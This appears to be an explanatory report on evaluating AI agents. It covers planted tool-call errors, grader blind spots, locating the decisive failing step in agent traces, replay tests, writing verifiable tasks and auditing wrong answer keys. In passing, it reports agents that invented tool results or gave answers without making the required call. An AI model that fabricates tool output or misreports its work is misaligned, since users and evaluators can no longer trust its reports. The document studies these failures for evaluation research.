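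| Model | Errors in clean runs | Errors with the wrong argument | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 53.1% | 89.1% | +36.0 |
| o3-mini | 22.9% | 57.1% | +34.3 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 42.3% | 75.4% | +33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.7% | 62.3% | +32.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 33.7% | 58.3% | +24.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.9% | 69.7% | +2.9 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 94.9% | 95.4% | +0.6 |

The planted error rarely had a chance to affect the last two models' answers, which may be why these models look robust. Gemini-2.0-Flash executed no tool calls in 165 of its 175 runs with a planted error, and GPT-4o-mini executed none in 95 of its runs with one. Across all models, there were 376 pairs in which the altered run executed at least one call and the tool rejected none. In these pairs, the error rate rose 44.7 points, from 26.3% to 71.0%. Gurram treats this increase as descriptive, not as a causal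 estimate, because the group depends on what happened after the interference.

In 157 of the 286 pairs that turned from right to wrong, the agent carried on without ever repeating the call with the correct argument. In the others, it mostly left out a required call, refused to answer or invented a tool result.

Graders that compared the answers with the stored references missed most of this effect:

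| Grader | All 1,085 pairs | The 376 pairs where calls ran cleanly |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based validator | +22.0 | +44.7 |
| Majority of three judge models | +2.5 | +9.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini as the only judge | +4.6 | +13.6 |
| Loose text test | −3.2 | −9.6 |

The references described the tasks without giving the correct values, so the judges had little to check the answers against. Their majority verdict was "wrong" for 67% of answers from clean runs and 70% of answers from runs with planted errors, which left few pairs where the verdict could change. On the text test, the planted errors even appeared to help, since an answer about the wrong city can still share words with the reference.

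The size of the effect is specific to this set-up. The models are several generations old, and the prompt didn't list the tools' parameters. When Gurram added them, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy in clean runs rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. Each model also ran each task only once per condition, so the estimate includes ordinary variation between runs. Even so, the gap between the graders doesn't depend on how good the agents were, because all the graders scored the same pairs.

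### Right answers with wrong steps

A wrong step need not spoil the answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions by three frontier models to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard problems. Physicists and language models labelled each solution's final answer and its first false step, and the lead author settled disagreements. The answer was wrong in 83 solutions. In 130 both the answer and the reasoning were right, and in the remaining 24 the answer was right but the reasoning contained an error. The researchers sorted those 24 by the role of the error:

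| Role of the error | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Part of an abandoned attempt, or repaired before the conclusion | 8 |
| In a supplementary claim | 7 |
| Numerical or algebraic, with no effect on the requested answer | 7 |
| A substantive failure in the argument for the answer | 2 |

In the last two solutions, the models reached correct answers by luck. One question asked whether a certain resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model reasoned about an amplitude instead and concluded "down", which is also true of the frequency. The other question asked how many values in a spectrum lie below 14. The model wrongly treated two of the values as identical. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was still right.

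Lucky answers appear to be more common elsewhere. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gathered responses to 2,500 science and engineering problems, and human annotators found that 17% had a correct outcome but a flawed derivation. This figure doesn't measure the same thing as the physics study's. PRIME's labels don't record whether a flaw affected the conclusion, while 22 of the 24 errors in the physics study did not affect it. The problems and models also differ.

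PRIME also shows that graders judge flawed derivations less accurately than wrong outcomes. Eighteen experts labeled its test set of about 2,530 responses, which were chosen because a model had given inconsistent verdicts on them. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the outcome correctly for 90% of the responses, but its accuracy fell to 79% when the derivation had to be sound too. The best model reached 89% on this stricter test. Training that rewards only the answer gives a lucky answer the same reward as a well-founded one. A 14-billion-parameter model scored 7 to 9 points higher on three mathematics tests when it was rewarded only if both the answer and the derivation passed than when it was rewarded for the answer alone.

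A model given the correct answer can still miss faulty reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight models to look for errors in the physics solutions. When the prompt included the correct answer, the models flagged 30 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong answers. On the 24 solutions with right answers and faulty reasoning, their detection rate fell by 8 points, though the confidence interval for the change ran from −20 to +3. The models could compare a solution's conclusion with the answer they were given, but that comparison doesn't reveal faulty reasoning when the conclusion is right.

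False answers did more harm. In a follow-up, Yeadon and colleagues told seven of the models that a solution's wrong conclusion was the known correct answer. The share of these solutions that the models flagged was 39 percentage points lower than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a model had previously found the first error without help, but it now passed the solution in 98 of them. For error-free solutions, the share flagged was 58 percentage points higher with a false answer than with the true one. The models blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning in 83% of the newly flagged cases, so a faulty answer key can send someone looking for a mistake in a correct step.

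### Defining the decisive step

Because errors can be harmless, failure attribution needs a rule for deciding which one counts. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, base theirs on a thought experiment. Let $\tau$ be the trace of a run, with $Z(\tau) = 1$ if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Replace the action at step $t$ with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later steps follow correctly from the change. Call the result $\tau^{(t)}$. The *decisive step* of a failed run is the earliest one whose correction would have led to success:

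$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}.$$

In the London trace, the rule selects the earlier step, the call for Manchester, even though the agent could have recovered later by noticing the wrong city in the tool's output.

Other datasets use different rules for which error to label. In LongRCA, as *CoLFA* (2026) describes it, the label goes to the earliest error that leads to the failure and that no later step corrects. When one agent instructs another, the error is assigned to the instruction if it already contained the mistake, and otherwise to the agent that departed from it. Yeadon and colleagues recorded the first false claim whether or not it mattered, because judging its consequences would have been less reliable. If the weather agent first asks for yesterday's forecast, corrects the date and then passes "Manchester", the first false step is the date, but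 the decisive one is the city. Accuracy figures from datasets with different rules are therefore not directly comparable.

### Reading the trace for suspects

Zhang and colleagues applied their definition to 184 failed runs of systems in which several agents with different roles work together. Three experts spent 84 hours between them on the labels for this dataset, called Who&When. The researchers then had GPT-4o search the traces in three ways:

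- **All at once.** The model reads the whole trace and names the agent and step at fault.
- **Step by step.** The model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search.** The model decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then repeats the question on that half until one step is left.

The figures below are averages over short and long traces, with and without the task's correct answer in the prompt.

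| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading everything at once helped the model identify the agent, but it chose the step less accurately than random guessing. Reading one step at a time identified the step more accurately, but used about five times as many tokens on the long traces. All three methods scored close to zero on the longest traces, which had 93 to 130 steps. The results are better if a developer needs only the approximate location of the step. Reading everything at once came within five steps of the labelled one in 43% of the long traces.

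One reason for these failures is that the consequences of a mistake often look worse than the mistake. A plausible but wrong argument may lead to error messages and repeated attempts, so a model that scores each step separately picks the last failed attempt. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this *downstream contamination*. Their method, SOAP, passes suspicion back to the earlier steps on which the abnormal ones depend:

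$$\tilde{S}_i = S_i + \gamma\,\frac{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}\,S_t}{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}}.$$

$S_i$ measures how abnormal step $i$ looks by itself, based on a language model's internal representation of it. The weight $w_{i,t}$ estimates how strongly a later step $t$ draws on step $i$, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later evidence counts. The step with the highest total is the suspected source of the error. *DeFA* (2026) also traces how errors spread from step to step, and its accuracy fell when the researchers removed the links between steps.

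A model can also be prompted to apply the same discipline. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) has a model read the trace several times and treat its first answer as provisional. On a later pass, the model must use quotations from the trace to establish whether a later step fixed each suspected error and whether an unbroken causal path leads from that error to the failure. It may change its answer only to an earlier cause that it can support with an exact quotation.

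### What the methods of October 2026 achieve

Newer models find the labelled step far more often than GPT-4o did. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted several of these models to find it on Who&When. The short traces average 9 steps and the long ones 29. The studies used different samples and prompts, so small differences between these rows mean little.

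| Method | Right step, short traces | Right step, long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, step by step, without the correct answer (2025) | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, direct prompt | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, direct prompt | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% |

Models are better at naming the agent, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 82% of the long traces. SOAP got its result with a much smaller model and built its scores without step labels, though it needed some for tuning. On two other sets of failed runs, from the TraceElephant benchmark, SOAP found the right step only 36% and 23% of the time.

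Small models may also hold more information about the failing step than their answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to recognise the labelled step. On short traces, a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B found the step in 48% of cases, while the same model answered correctly in only 13% when prompted. Part of the difference may come from training, since only the probe learned from labelled examples. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that raw activations only weakly separate root causes from other steps, and trained another model to separate them better.

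### Correcting the suspect and rerunning

A suspected step is only a guess until someone corrects it and checks whether the task then succeeds. For the London run, the tester would restore the state just before the tool call, change "Manchester" to "London" and let the agent continue. One success proves little, because the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt without the correction. In one of the settings that *MASIF* (2026) tested, 42.1% of failed runs succeeded when restarted with no correction, and correcting the suspected step brought no clear further benefit.

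Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, therefore compare the correction with a placebo. They rerun the agent $k = 5$ times with a replacement action at the suspect step, and five more times with the original action. If $m$ of the corrected reruns and $m_0$ of the placebo reruns succeed, the *causal repair* is

$$\frac{m - m_0}{k}.$$

If all five London reruns succeeded, and one of the five Manchester reruns also succeeded because the agent noticed the wrong city, the correction would score 100 − 20 = 80 points.

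The tests used a simulated back office of an online shop, where agents handled refunds, product recalls and damage reports. For each of 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, a model had to choose one step and a replacement action for it. Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair score of the 13 models, at 51.3 points, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. Five of the runs were not repaired by any model. The scores depend partly on the small agents that had to finish the task after the correction, so a good diagnosis can still score zero.

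A successful repair also doesn't always identify the original mistake. In the London run, making a new call for London just before the final answer would work as well as correcting the first call. Canale and Soulis therefore describe their score as a measure of where an intervention is effective, which may not be where the earliest cause lies. *TrajAudit* (2026), which studied failed coding runs, similarly concludes that if the agent succeeds after a step is corrected, that step probably lay on a causal path to the failure but was not necessarily the only cause.

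*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes an approach for testers who don't know the correct action. The agent chooses again at the suspect step, the run continues from there, and the tester measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts. All of these methods need an environment that the tester can restore, which is possible with a simulated weather tool but not after an email has reached a customer.

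### Disagreement over the labels

Low accuracy on these benchmarks partly reflects uncertainty about the right answer. Experts often disagree about the step at fault, even when they agree that something went wrong:

- Annotators of the coding runs in TrajAudit reached a Cohen's κ of 0.78 on the earliest decisive step.
- In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), the source of the TraceElephant runs, a similar chance-corrected measure, Krippendorff's α, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step before the annotators discussed their differences.
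- The human and model annotators of the physics solutions chose the same first false step 51% of the time when both named one, against 15% by chance.

The labels in Who&When have further problems. Wang, Wen and colleagues compared them with their own annotations of 88 runs, and in 37 they placed the origin of the fault before the labelled decisive step. Some of the disagreement comes from a different definition, and their annotator, a Claude model, rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the 95 failed runs it examined. A plain text search gave clearer evidence. In 26 of the dataset's 58 long runs, a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written. In most of these runs, a different agent is labelled as responsible.

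An attribution method can also score well without analyzing the failures. Canale and Soulis cite work by Naagarajan and Streif, who found that always naming the last step is correct for 67% to 96% of failures on some existing test sets. In ReplayRCA, a strong model lost 17.1 points when it could intervene only at the last step. Comparing a method with the fixed last-step guess and rerunning a sample of its corrections are worthwhile checks before trusting it.

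### Where a geochemical simulation goes wrong

In scientific work, the hidden steps may fill an entire input file. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 multiple-choice questions about water chemistry. Each answer comes from PHREEQC, a program that calculates, for example, which minerals will dissolve or form in a solution. The agent must describe the problem in an input file, run the program, find the relevant value in the output and choose an option.

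Without the simulator, the models answered 27% to 42% of the questions correctly. With it, the two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached about 84%. Experts reviewed the remaining failures and found that the chain tended to break in different places for different models:

| Step | What went wrong | Where it was typical |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the input | The file ran but described the wrong problem, for example because it left out a setting for electric charge | Claude Opus 4.6; more serious modelling errors in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 |
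| Running the program | The agent kept retrying until it used up its 24 steps | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Reading the output | The correct value was in the output file, but the agent didn't use it | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 |
| Giving an answer | The agent ran out of steps without choosing an option | Gemini 3 Flash Preview, on most questions |

The missing charge setting resembles the Manchester error in that the program accepts the file and correctly solves the wrong problem. The failures in reading the output had a different remedy. The agents normally received a table of contents and had to open the relevant sections themselves. Giving them the output directly, cut to 100,000 characters if necessary, raised GPT-5.1's score from 54% to 63.5% and Gemini 3 Flash Preview's from 23.5% to 47%, but barely changed the scores of the stronger models.

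With the simulator, each of the five stronger agents also answered incorrectly between 10 and 32 questions that the same model had gotten right without it. Some of those earlier answers were probably lucky guesses, since always choosing the most common option would have scored 31.5%. Chance also affects runs with the simulator. Over four such runs, GPT-5.1 switched between right and wrong answers on 118 of the 200 questions, so a diagnosis based on one failed run may not explain the next.

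## Writing a checkable task and its reference solution

Calling 61 °F a mistake assumes that the question about London has one right answer. As the user asked it, it has several, and a grader that stores only one of them will fail agents that gave another. The author of a test can prevent most of this by working in order:

1. Fix every condition that affects the answer.
2. Decide whether the agent should deliver a value, a changed state or a file.
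3. Write a reference solution, a runnable procedure that produces the reference answer or the required end state.
4. Rerun it from a clean start.
5. Have someone else solve the task from the prompt alone.
6. Confirm that the task needs the tool.

### Fixing the conditions

The original question leaves room for at least five other answers. The readings below, apart from London's 18 °C, are invented.

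| Left open | Another defensible answer | Words that settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Which London | 77 °F, for London, Ontario | "London, England" |
| Which day | 68 °F, if London's date is a day ahead of the user's | "on 14 May 2026" |
| Which source | 62.6 °F, from a different weather service | "use the weather tool" |
| Forecast or measurement | 66.2 °F, as measured that afternoon | "the forecast issued at 06:00" |
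| How precise | "about 64 degrees" | "to one decimal place" |

A version that closes these gaps could read:

> Use the weather tool to look up the high for London, England, on 14 May 2026, in the forecast issued at 06:00 London time that day. Convert it to degrees Fahrenheit and reply with only the number, to one decimal place.

Now "64.4" is the only right answer, so exact match can grade the text, but confirming the tool call still requires the trace. The author should also pick a day on which each likely mistake gives a different number, so that a call for Manchester can't produce 64.4 by coincidence.

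Scientific tasks have more conditions to specify, such as which kind of band gap to report for a semiconductor. *AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write data-analysis tasks for agents. In one, the agent must pick the protein fragment that a certain immune molecule is most likely to display. The prompt specifies the prediction program, its version and its default settings, because another program might rank the fragments differently.

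If the author wants to accept ordinary rounding, the check needs a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Let $a$ be the reference value, $V$ the set of other values that should pass, and $W$ the set of values that foreseeable mistakes would produce. The tolerance has to satisfy

$$\max_{v \in V} |v - a| \;\le\; \varepsilon \;<\; \min_{w \in W} |w - a|.$$

In the London example, 64 should pass and is 0.4 degrees from the reference. The nearest mistake, 66, is 1.6 degrees away, and an agent gets it by doubling the Celsius figure and adding 30. A tolerance of one degree works, but two degrees would let the faulty conversion through. If no tolerance satisfies both conditions, the author needs different data or a stricter format. Reviewers for *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark that experts build from their own workflows, look for tolerances that are too narrow or too loose.

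### Value, state or file

A single value is easiest to check. But if the user wants the forecast in a calendar, the agent should change the calendar, and the task author has to specify the entry it must contain and which other entries must stay the same. If the user wants a week of highs in a spreadsheet, the prompt needs to specify the column names, units and row order, unless the check accepts any sensible layout.

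Some values are awkward to write as text. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), a set of very hard mathematics problems, avoids this by having the model submit a short Python function. The function must return an object of a stated type, often an integer or a symbolic expression. The grader can then compare mathematical objects instead of interpreting notation.

### A solution that runs

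For the rewritten London question, the reference solution could take two lines:

```python
high = weather("London", country="GB", date="2026-05-14", issued="06:00")
print(round(high["celsius"] * 9 / 5 + 32, 1))  # 64.4
```

A program is more useful than a stored number as a reference solution because people can inspect each step and rerun the program when the data or the tool changes. It should use a saved copy of the weather record, since a live service may revise or delete old forecasts.

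A clean start means a new process and an empty working folder. Otherwise the script may depend on a file or variable left over from an earlier attempt. *ToolGate* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also removes the proposed answer from the copy of the task that the script can read, so that the script cannot copy it.

Successful reruns show only that the script produces the same result each time. A script that looked up Manchester would print the same wrong temperature on every run, and nothing in the output would show that the script contradicts the task.

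### Solving it from the prompt alone

Task writers know what they meant, so they tend to overlook details they left out. A second solver, who gets the prompt, files and tools but not the reference solution, must rely on the written task. If the solver's answer differs from the reference, either the writer or the solver made a mistake, or the prompt allows both answers.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses a model for the first round of review. Professionals draft tasks from their own work, and a review agent attempts each draft through the same interface that the tested agents will use. Two randomly assigned people must also accept the task, or it goes back to its author.

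Task descriptions in coding tests often omit details. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), engineers rated five verdicts as wrong, and all five had failed an agent over something the task description left out. *TestJack* (2026) found underspecified prompts in 29 of the 113 tasks in another benchmark.

### ToolGate and the need for a tool

A task with one clear answer can still fail to test tool use, because the model may know the answer or work it out unaided. ToolGate automatically screens for such tasks. Zhang and colleagues applied it to FEniCSx, software for the finite-element method, which divides a shape into small pieces and approximates the solution of an equation on each. GPT-5.5 wrote 500 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, a proposed answer and a script.

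One question describes a square divided into triangles and bent according to a formula. The agent has to solve an equation on the bent shape and report an integral to six decimal places. The prompt specifies the number of triangles, the direction of their diagonals and the precision of the numerical integration, because each can change the last digits. The reference script returned 0.060723, and so did an agent that wrote its own solution. GPT-5.4, working without the software, chose 0.060074 all three times.

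The final screening went as follows:

| Filter | Candidates | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The script reproduces the proposed answer | 500 | 22 | 478 |
| GPT-5.4 fails without the software | 478 | 127 | 351 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 fails without the software | 351 | 95 | 256 |
| GPT-5.5, with its default reasoning, fails without the software | 256 | 121 | 135 |
| A GPT-5.5 agent succeeds with the software | 135 | 5 | 130 |
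| No exact duplicates | 130 | 2 | 128 |

The first filter catches broken scripts and invented answers. The next three, which together removed 343 candidates, catch questions that a model can answer from the wording, from memory or by reasoning. The agent's attempt is meant to catch questions that models failed because the questions were broken or underspecified.

The screens without software also throw away good questions. Each model answered every question three times, with the options in random order, and a question was out if at least two answers were right. A model that guesses blindly among four options meets that standard with probability

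$$3\left(\tfrac14\right)^2\tfrac34 + \left(\tfrac14\right)^3 = \tfrac{10}{64} \approx 0.16.$$

Three screens of pure guessing would therefore discard about 40% of sound questions. GPT-5.4 did only slightly better than guessing, with individual answers right 28% to 33% of the time, depending on the position of the correct option. Some questions also gave clues, since the correct option was one of the two middle values in 80% of them. Requiring the model to write the number itself would remove most lucky guesses.

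An earlier version of the first screen was worse because it kept the answer options in a fixed order. The generator had put the right answer at C in 44% of cases, and GPT-5.4 chose C in 66% of its calls. This version had rejected 260 questions as easy, but 191 of them no longer counted as easy once the options were shuffled.

Whether a question needs the software also depends on the model. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 disagreed on 167 of the 478 questions. Of the 256 that both failed, GPT-5.5 solved 49 with reasoning turned off and 121 with its default setting. A newer model may solve more, so the screen needs repeating as models improve. The comparison also doesn't isolate the software's effect, because the unaided models answered directly while the agent could work through many steps. Running the same agent with and without the tool would be a fairer test.

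Requiring that an agent succeed introduces a different bias, because it removes valid tasks that no current agent can solve in the time allowed, here five minutes. Only five questions failed at this stage, and Zhang and colleagues recommend reviewing such cases. In a field where agents often fail, though, the rule could remove the most valuable tasks. The rule also makes the remaining tasks unsuitable for ranking the agent that helped select them.

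An audit after the screening found the most serious problem, a recurring error in how 97 of the 130 remaining questions handled FEniCSx's data layout. The audit was inconclusive for five more. The scripts had run and the agent had chosen the proposed answers, but the computation didn't match the question. GPT-5.5 had both written and solved the questions, so it may have made the same mistake twice. A model from another company might not have helped, since Claude Opus 4.8 solved 209 of the 212 questions in an earlier, overlapping selection. Agreement between two solvers is better evidence when they are unlikely to share a misconception, which is a good reason to include a human expert.

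### Three sources of references

Experts can base tasks on real work and know which conventions matter. For *Agents' Last Exam*, experts submit a workflow, engineers turn it into a running environment, and a committee checks the reference output before accepting the task. This takes far more labour per task than ToolGate's generator, which needed about three and a half minutes per candidate, and it doesn't guarantee correct references. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's 350 problems, which expert mathematicians had written and vetted. The review led Epoch AI to correct 135 problems in June and remove another 12, together 42% of the set.

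A second approach is to run the tools first and write the question afterwards. In *SciAgentGym*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) map which of their 1,780 scientific tools can feed into each other, based on the type of data each takes and returns. Their program picks a chain of compatible tools, chooses starting values, runs the chain and records every result. A language model then writes a question whose answer is the final output, and replaces the intermediate results with vaguer descriptions, such as "slightly cloudy" for a turbidity of 47.3.

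The reference answer in such a task comes from a computation that actually ran, so the weaker part is the question. If the agent can recompute the turbidity from the starting values, the vague description does no harm, but if it can't, several answers may fit. A chain of tools can also run correctly but have no scientific purpose, since two tools may accept each other's data even if no researcher would want to combine them.

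Shen and colleagues use these questions for training but build their benchmark differently. They took about 5,000 existing questions and dropped those that four leading models got right more than half the time on average. They kept a remaining question only if a run with the tools produced a complete, valid trace and experts then confirmed that the question required several steps of reasoning. GPT-5 solves 32.3% of the final 259 tasks without tools and 41.3% with them. Because the filter selected for difficulty, some of these tasks may not need a tool.

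The third approach starts with problems that people have already solved. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TOOLMATH*, turned the steps of written solutions to competition problems into 12,369 small Python tools, each with a description and defined inputs. They tested whether each tool worked as described, and kept a question if a model reached the right answer in a run that used at least one of the intended tools. People examined and repaired the ambiguous or rejected cases. The reference answer is taken from the original problem, so any error in that answer carries over.

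Most of these problems don't need the tools. GPT-5 answered 99.2% of them correctly while calling a tool on 3.9%. When Choi and colleagues replaced the intended tools with ones made for other problems, GPT-5 still scored 99.0%. Claude 4.6 scored about the same but called tools on 66% of the questions, so frequent tool use doesn't show that a task needs them. A more direct test of whether a task needs a tool is to replace the tool with an unrelated one and measure the drop in accuracy.

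Choi and colleagues also avoided one of ToolGate's biases. No model had produced a valid run on 329 of the questions with the automatically extracted tools, so people wrote new tools for them by hand. These questions became a separate hard set, where accuracy depended much more on having the right tools.

### Hard or ambiguous

If every agent fails a task, the task may be hard, the prompt may be ambiguous, or the reference may be wrong. The failure rate is the same in all three cases, so Kim and colleagues rate verifiability and difficulty separately. The agent makes three independent attempts at each new task, and a judge model then examines the reference, the answers and the traces. The judge first decides whether the question and data support a unique answer. If they do, the task is rated easy if all three attempts succeeded, hard if none did, and moderate otherwise. The system revises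 the task for up to ten rounds, stopping once it is both verifiable and hard.

One task asked for the number of molecules in a sequencing experiment. Laboratories attach a short random barcode to each molecule before copying it, so they can later tell copies from originals. In the first version, an agent could find the answer by counting the distinct barcodes. The revised data contained reading errors, which made a single barcode appear in several slightly different forms. In all three attempts, the agents counted these variants as separate molecules. They understood the question but misinterpreted the data, so the difficulty was in the task itself. If they had disagreed about whether to count molecules before or after copying, the wording would have been at fault.

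The same model writes, solves and judges the tasks in this system, and the system looks for tasks that the model fails. If the judge misses a wrong reference, the faulty task would look like a successful hard one. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 81.2% on the biology tasks it had written, and the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0%. A better model could not reliably match an arbitrary wrong reference, so most of those tasks probably had a sound one. GPT-6 Astra scored only 81.0% on the biology tasks written by Claude Opus 4.8, so more of those may be faulty.

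### How a wrong reference shows in the results

A wrong reference turns correct answers into recorded mistakes, and the better the model, the more its apparent mistakes consist of these. Suppose a share $e$ of the references are wrong and a model finds the true answer to a share $\theta$ of the questions, regardless of the reference. If its wrong answers never happen to match a wrong reference, the share of its recorded mistakes that are really correct answers is

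$$\frac{e\theta}{(1-\theta) + e\theta}.$$

When 5% of reference solutions are wrong, the share of answers marked wrong that are actually correct rises from about 5% for a model that is right half the time to 71% for a model that is right 98% of the time.

The clearest sign of a wrong reference answer is that strong models all agree on a different one. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes how Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder looked for such cases in MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They ran twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 questions, and in 69 cases all twelve agreed on an answer that contradicted the key. The key was wrong in 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had already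 found 34 of the errors.

One of the questions was about the effect on US net exports and GDP when an American buys an entertainment system made in China. According to the key, both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. GDP is the sum

$$Y = C + I + G + (X - M),$$

where $C$ is consumption, $I$ investment, $G$ government purchases, $X$ exports and $M$ imports. The purchase adds the same amount to $C$ and $M$, so GDP doesn't change, and the models were right.

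Unanimous disagreement was a reliable warning in this study, but it would have missed 51 of the 85 errors that MMLU-Redux had corrected. It is also less reliable when few models vote, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), which used three models on questions about images, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 26% expected if their errors were unrelated. The three failed attempts at the barcode task also made the same mistake, and the reference was apparently right.

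An audit of medical questions in *From Small to Large* (2026) shows where faults concentrate. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the answer keys without seeing how any model had answered, and a second reviewer, with instructions to defend the key, rechecked each objection:

| Questions | Reviewed | Objection upheld |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve models were right | 60 | 0 |
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 (13%) |
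| All twelve models were wrong | 107 | 65 (61%) |

Clinicians have not yet reviewed these objections, and most may reflect ambiguity more than error. Among the questions on which the leading models disagreed, the reviewers judged 39 ambiguous and only four answer keys wrong. Dropping all 125 questions raised each model's score by two to three points and barely changed the ranking.

Faulty references can distort a harder test much more. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Sous (2026) reports that experts audited recorded errors on six physics benchmarks and traced most of them to wrong references, faulty grading or unclear questions. After they corrected or excluded the flawed items in one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. A low score on a difficult test is therefore weak evidence about a model until someone has checked the references for the answers marked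 wrong.

### The cost of a single right answer

The main objection to this procedure is that it can remove the judgement the author wanted to measure. Someone who asks for "the high in London" may appreciate an assistant that notices there are two Londons. The rewritten prompt specifies which London, so the agent only has to look up the temperature and convert it.

Ratings in *AutoSciBench* give the objection some support. On a scale from 1 to 5, two judge models gave a set of human-written tasks about materials-science software 4.76 for verifiability but 1.49 for usefulness. Tasks by Claude Opus 4.8 in the same field scored 3.49 for verifiability and 4.17 for usefulness. But the trade-off isn't inevitable, because in computational biology the tasks by GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than the human-written ones on both verifiability (4.08 against 2.43) and usefulness (3.80 against 3.62). The two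 judges also wrote the model-written tasks, so their ratings call for some caution.

One solution is to fix the answer and leave the method open. In another task from Kim and colleagues, the agent receives DNA data from a tumour and from healthy tissue and must count how many of 45 markers have become unstable in the tumour. The answer is a whole number from 0 to 45, which a program can check instantly. The agent must distinguish real instability from contamination and from gained or lost copies of a gene, and the prompt gives no method for doing so. The correct count is known because the task's author built the data. With data from real patients, experts might disagree about some of the markers.

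Another approach is to test the handling of vague requests separately. *AM-Bench* (2026) pairs fully specified tasks with variants that lack part of the goal, context or constraints. An agent that succeeds on the full version but fails on the vague one can do the work but handles missing information badly. For London, the vague version would omit "England", and the check could accept either a question about which London the user meant or an answer that names the city and country the agent assumed.

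A request such as "What should I wear in London today?" has no single correct answer, because sensible people would give different advice from the same forecast. A program can still check whether the agent looked up the right city and reported its temperature correctly, but judging the advice requires a rubric or a human grader.

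## Checking tool calls, final state and reported values

The trace of a London run lists each tool call, its arguments and what the tool returned. A program can use this record to catch errors that don't show in the final sentence, but whoever writes the check has to decide how much of the record to grade. A check that requires a fixed sequence of calls fails agents that found another good route. Grading only the end result avoids this, but it passes agents that guessed or broke a rule along the way.

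### Four conditions for a correct run

The validator that Gurram used to measure the effect of planted errors tests four conditions:

| Condition | What must hold | A run that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| $T$, tools | The agent made every call the task requires, in the right order where order matters | Asked to book a meeting if Friday at 10:00 is free, the agent books it without looking at the calendar |
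| $P$, parameters | Those calls ran with the right arguments | Asked about London, the agent looks up Manchester |
| $S$, state | The agent made exactly the changes the task requires | The agent books the same meeting twice |
| $A$, answer | The answer gives every required value, and the right tool output supports each value it gives | The tool returns 18 °C for London, and the agent reports 66 °F |

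A run is correct only if it meets all four:

$$\text{correct} = T \wedge P \wedge S \wedge A,$$

where ∧ means "and". If the task only asks for information, $S$ plays no part.

$T$ does not penalize extra look-ups. $P$ ignores differences in capitalization or date format. $A$ also accepts values from the user's request, unit conversions and simple summaries such as a mean. It allows a difference of one degree. Output from a call for the wrong city never counts as support, even if the agent copied it accurately.

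The five London answers come out as follows:

| Final answer | $T$ | $P$ | $A$ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "64.4 °F", after a call for London | Pass | Pass | Pass | Right |
| "about 64 degrees" | Pass | Pass | Pass | Right |
| "the high in London will be 61 °F", after a call for Manchester | Pass | Fail | Fail | Wrong |
| "64.4 °F", with no tool call | Fail | No call to check | Pass | Wrong |
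| "18 °C" | Pass | Pass | Pass | Right |

Two of the answers are the same string, "64.4 °F", but only one is backed by a call, and only $T$ distinguishes them. If the same answer came from a call for Manchester on a day when both cities had the same high, it would fail only on $P$. Such cases are common enough to affect a score. When Gurram graded 1,040 traces both ways, $A$ alone accepted 49.4% and the full rule accepted 41.5%.

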